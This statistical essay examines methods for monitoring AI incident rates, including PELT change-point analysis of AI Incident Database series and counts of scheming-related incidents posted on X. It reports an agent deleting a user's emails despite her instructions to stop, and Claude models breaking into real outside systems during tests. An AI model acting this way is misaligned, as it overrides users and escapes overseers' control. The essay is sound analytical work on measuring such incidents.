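Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, applied change-point methods to the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies mainly on news reports and held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025. To find breaks they used PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), an algorithm that divides a finished series into segments, each with its own average. It picks the set of breaks that minimizes

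misfit + penalty × number of breaks,

where the misfit is the sum of squared distances between each value and the average of its segment.

Suppose the monthly counts are 2, 1, 2, 1, 4, 5, 4 and 5. With no break, the average is 3 and the misfit is 20. A break after the fourth month gives averages of 1.5 and 4.5 and cuts the misfit to 2, so it is justified if the penalty is below 18. Further breaks would reduce the misfit by at most a third of a point each. Any penalty between 0.33 and 18 therefore selects only this break, though real series are seldom so clear.

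PELT finds the best division without trying every combination. Let F(t) be the lowest total for the first t months and C(s, t) the misfit of a single segment running from month s + 1 to month t. Then

F(t) = min over s < t of [F(s) + C(s, t) + penalty],

with F(0) = −penalty, so that the first segment carries no charge. The algorithm works forward through the series and keeps a list of months that could still be the latest break. It drops month s as soon as F(s) + C(s, t) exceeds F(t), because from then on a break at t will always be the better choice.

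The penalty plays the same role as the threshold in a CUSUM. For a series scaled to unit variance, a common default is twice the logarithm of the number of observations, which is 9 or 10 for series of this length. Abraham and colleagues used 2.43 for incidents with self-driving cars and 3.0 for deepfakes. If they scaled the car data this way, a penalty of 2.43 would usually produce at least one break in pure noise. They also tuned that penalty to make the breaks line up with known events, so the match is weak evidence that the breaks are real.

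### Self-driving cars: news reports against mandatory reports

Self-driving car records are one of the few available checks on incident data drawn from media reports. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues ran PELT on both records from January 2019 to February 2025.

| Source | Breaks |
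|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | February 2021, October 2022, November 2024 |
| Mandatory collision reports | April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023, November 2024 |

Two of the breaks coincide, but this may be chance. All eight dates fall a multiple of five months after January 2019, which suggests that the software considered only every fifth month as a possible break, as some change-point programs do by default. That would leave 14 possible dates. If the breaks fell on these dates at random, at least two of the three would match about 27% of the time.

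The monthly counts were also only weakly related, with a correlation of 0.12. The paper concludes that the media-based record can't recover the pattern in the mandatory one. This is probably right, but the low counts partly explain the weak correlation. The database averaged less than one incident a month, against about ten collisions in the mandatory reports. Even if it had contained a random sample of those collisions, and the collision rate had a standard deviation of half its average, the expected correlation would be only about 0.35. The database also includes incidents outside California and incidents involving Tesla cars under human supervision, which the mandatory reports don't cover.

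Cruise's case shows the effect of reporting more directly. The company suspended its driverless cars in October 2023, after one of them dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the mandatory record fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, and PELT found a break at that point in the company's own series. In the AI Incident Database, the measure of risk rose after the suspension because media coverage surged. The mandatory count fell because Cruise had stopped driving, so the fall doesn't measure how safe its cars were per mile.

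From December 2020 to November 2024, the period covered by the mileage figures, the database recorded 39 incidents and the companies drove 23.4 million miles in California, or about 1.7 incidents per million miles. The raw count was flat and the rate per mile drifted down. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that growing use, not growing risk, was sustaining the number of incidents. The decline in the rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so the data are also compatible with no change in risk per mile. Abraham and colleagues argue that a panel of experts should combine statistics of this kind with knowledge of where and how companies have deployed the technology.

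### A doubtful break in deepfake incidents

Deepfakes have no equivalent of mileage, so Abraham and colleagues built an index from the stars that users had given eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, halving each star's weight every 24 months. They regressed monthly incident counts on this index, Google searches for "deepfake" and a curved time trend, then ran PELT on the residuals. PELT placed the main break in March 2022, after which the residuals were higher on average until the data ended in September 2025.

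The paper links the break to the release of Roop and FaceFusion, two face-swapping tools. Both appeared on GitHub in 2023, more than a year after the break, so they can't have caused it. Their timing fits the surge in the raw counts better. Those counts averaged 0.7 a month in the 15 months to December 2022 and 6.7 a month over the next two years.

The date of the break also depends on the settings. A lower penalty gives five segments instead of three, and the first clearly elevated one starts in January 2023. A rerun with the same 24-month half-life as the main analysis puts the main break in September 2021. The later years still differ from the earlier ones in all of these checks. The paper calls the change irreversible, but in the five-segment version the incident count relative to the availability of tools returns almost to its long-run average in the last eight months, even though the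 raw count was then at its highest, 13.2 a month.

Looking for breaks in a regression's residuals has a more basic problem. If incidents follow a differently shaped curve from the one in the regression, the residuals will sit above zero for some stretches and below it for others. PELT will then report breaks where the curve stops fitting, even if the risk didn't change there. Adjusting for Google searches may also remove part of a real rise, since a wave of harmful deepfakes would itself make people search for the word.

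The paper's estimates of policy effects are even weaker. It compares the three months before and after an August 2020 TikTok policy and reports that the policy sharply reduced deepfake risk. At the time, the database recorded about one deepfake incident every four months, so the result probably depends on one or two incidents.

### Scheming-related incidents on X

A much denser series comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs searched the social network X for posts with screenshots or transcripts of AI systems misbehaving. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what users or developers intend. Their count also includes related behaviour, such as an agent deleting files after its user told it not to.

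From 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026, the researchers collected about 3.4 million posts that matched their search terms. An inexpensive language model discarded all but 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence, and 895 scored at least 5. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents. Three quarters of these scored exactly 5, a moderate signal on that scale.

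The first 32 days contained 65 incidents and the last 32 contained 319, a rise from about 2 a day to about 10. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI rose 1.3-fold. Growth in general talk about misbehaving AI therefore doesn't explain the 4.9-fold rise in incidents.

Errors by the scoring model also probably don't explain the rise. If the model wrongly accepted one irrelevant post in 1,000, about 180 of the 895 posts would be mistakes, and the researchers' check of 52 posts against human scores could not rule that out. But such mistakes would grow in step with the number of posts scored, so they would make the real rise look smaller.

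The main test compares the first month with the last, so it shows that the rate rose but not when. A regression on all 152 days estimated growth of 47% a month. Steady growth at that pace would produce almost exactly the observed rise between the two end months, but a single jump in January could produce the same rise. Steady growth would have produced about 415 incidents in the 88 days between the end months, but there were only 314, so much of the rise probably came late. The paper lists nine major releases of models and agent tools during the period, and an analyst would need to run a change-point method on the daily counts to see which of them the rise followed.

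Later figures suggest that the series did not climb steadily. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the Centre's counts as 158 incidents in June and 306 in July. English-language coverage, such as The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026), also led with the near doubling. The increase is far too large to be chance. However, July's rate of 9.9 a day is about the same as in the month to 12 March, so the rate had fallen in between.

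The running total supports the same conclusion. It reached 1,664 by 9 August, according to DoNews' *英国AI失控事件激增* (2026), a machine-written news summary. This means 966 incidents were added in the 150 days after the study ended, or 6.4 a day. The same summary gives a record rate of 11.3 a day for the 30 days to 7 August, only slightly above the level in March. These comparisons assume that the Centre did not change its search terms or scoring.

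### Enough incidents, but no denominator

At these rates, an analyst could detect a change quickly. With a baseline of 2 incidents a day, a Poisson CUSUM designed to detect a doubling gains an average of 4 × 0.693 − 2 = 0.77 units of evidence a day after the rate doubles. If the analyst accepts one false alarm in ten years, the first-order estimate of the detection delay is log(3,650)/0.77, or about 11 days. If the rate climbed by 47% a month instead of doubling at once, the alarm would come after about seven weeks.

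The alarm would not show which of the three factors had changed. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they have no denominator, meaning the number of interactions in which a model could have schemed but did not. Use of agents grew quickly during those months. If the 1.7-fold rise in posts is a rough measure of the growth in reporting, a 2.9-fold rise in incidents remains to be explained. If the use of agents also grew 2.9-fold, the risk per use did not change.

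Collecting more incidents would barely narrow the estimate of the change in risk per use. Random variation alone puts the true rise in the count between about 3.4-fold and 7-fold, a factor of 1.4 either way. If the growth in agent use and the growth in reporting are each known only to within a factor of two, the change in risk per use is uncertain by a factor of about 2.8 either way. Ten times as many incidents would reduce that factor to 2.7, while a reliable figure for the growth in use would reduce it to about 2.2. Reliable figures for both use and reporting would reduce it to 1.4.

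### Incidents with a common cause

The calculations so far treat incidents as separate events, but one event can generate many reports. In February 2026 an agent deleted a user's emails while ignoring her instructions to stop, and the story produced 112 of the 895 high-scoring posts within 17 days. In the CUSUM above, each post would add 0.693 and each day subtract 2. Over the 17 days, those posts alone would raise the sum by a net 44 or so, more than five times the threshold of 8.2.

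Merging posts about the same event removes most of this effect. If causes arise independently at a constant rate and each produces m reports, the variance of the count divided by its average is

E[m²] / E[m],

where E means the average over causes. The square gives large clusters a great deal of weight. For the posts on X this ratio is about 15, almost entirely because of the deleted emails, and without that story it would be about 1.5. The AI Incident Database shows the same pattern. In an analysis by report date, Abraham and colleagues found a variance 12 to 14 times the average. When they counted each self-driving incident once, on the day it happened, the ratio was 1.2.

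Separate incidents can share a cause. Anthropic disclosed four cases between 30 July and 9 September 2026 in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. As Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. If an analyst had expected one such break-in a year, the probability of four independent ones within six weeks would be less than 1 in 100,000. If the four count as one failure of the test set-up, the probability of at least one such failure in six weeks is about 11%, which is no reason to conclude that anything had shifted. These are also disclosure dates, which can cluster because a company has just searched its logs.

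The incidents matter despite their shared cause, because each one shows what a model did once it had access, and Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned. But for estimating a rate, the number of independent causes matters more than the number of break-ins. An investigator has to read the reports to count the causes, because software that merges similar texts will treat four break-ins at four companies as separate.

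Databases can also count summaries of incidents as incidents. The OECD's automated incident monitor lists news coverage of the July figures as an incident, titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*. Mengesha and colleagues found a larger distortion when they used a language model to estimate the number of harmful self-harm conversations behind entries in the AI Incident Database. The estimate was 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries that summarized many conversations.

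### What the corrections need

Correcting for exposure is simple once there is a denominator. The Poisson CUSUM already includes it, and a regression can include its logarithm as a fixed term. The denominator has to cover the same systems, places and dates as the incidents, so California's mileage does not match the database's national incidents. Where no direct figure exists, Mengesha and colleagues suggest combining partial sources, then asking experts for a range, and giving no estimate if that range spans more than a factor of 100.

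Reporting delay makes the latest months look safer than they were. The usual correction divides the count so far by the share of incidents that the database has normally recorded by that stage. If the database has recorded three incidents and the usual share is 20%, the estimate is 15. Its standard error is about 9, compared with about 4 for a complete count of 15, so an alarm needs wider limits for recent months. The correction requires the date each incident happened and the date it entered the database, and it assumes that delays are stable. If editors start working faster after a prominent case, the correction will overestimate the count and create an apparent surge.

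Delays differ widely between subjects. The average was 170 days for self-driving cars, while the median for deepfakes since 2021 was one day. A monitor based on the self-driving records could therefore miss a change for months, even with a perfect statistical method.

To correct for overdispersion, the analyst multiplies the Poisson variance by a factor estimated from past data. The factor was 1.8 for the daily incidents on X, so detecting a doubling of the rate takes about 19 days instead of 11. The estimate requires a long period in which the underlying rate did not change, because a shift also adds variance. If incidents follow a Poisson distribution at 2 a day for half the period and 4 a day for the other half, the factor for the whole period is 1.33, although it is 1 within each half. Using 1.33 would treat part of the change as noise.

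Mengesha and colleagues describe the incident-reporting laws as they stood in May 2026. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems and of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but it doesn't require anyone to combine or publish the reports. California's law and a New York law that takes effect in 2027 apply only to a few leading developers and the most serious events, and neither requires public disclosure. Mandatory reporting would make the share of incidents recorded higher and more stable, but calculating an incident rate would still require a measure of usage. California's rules for self-driving cars provide one by requiring companies to report mileage as well as collisions. For AI agents, the equivalent would be the number of sessions each month for each model version, which developers could take from their usage logs.
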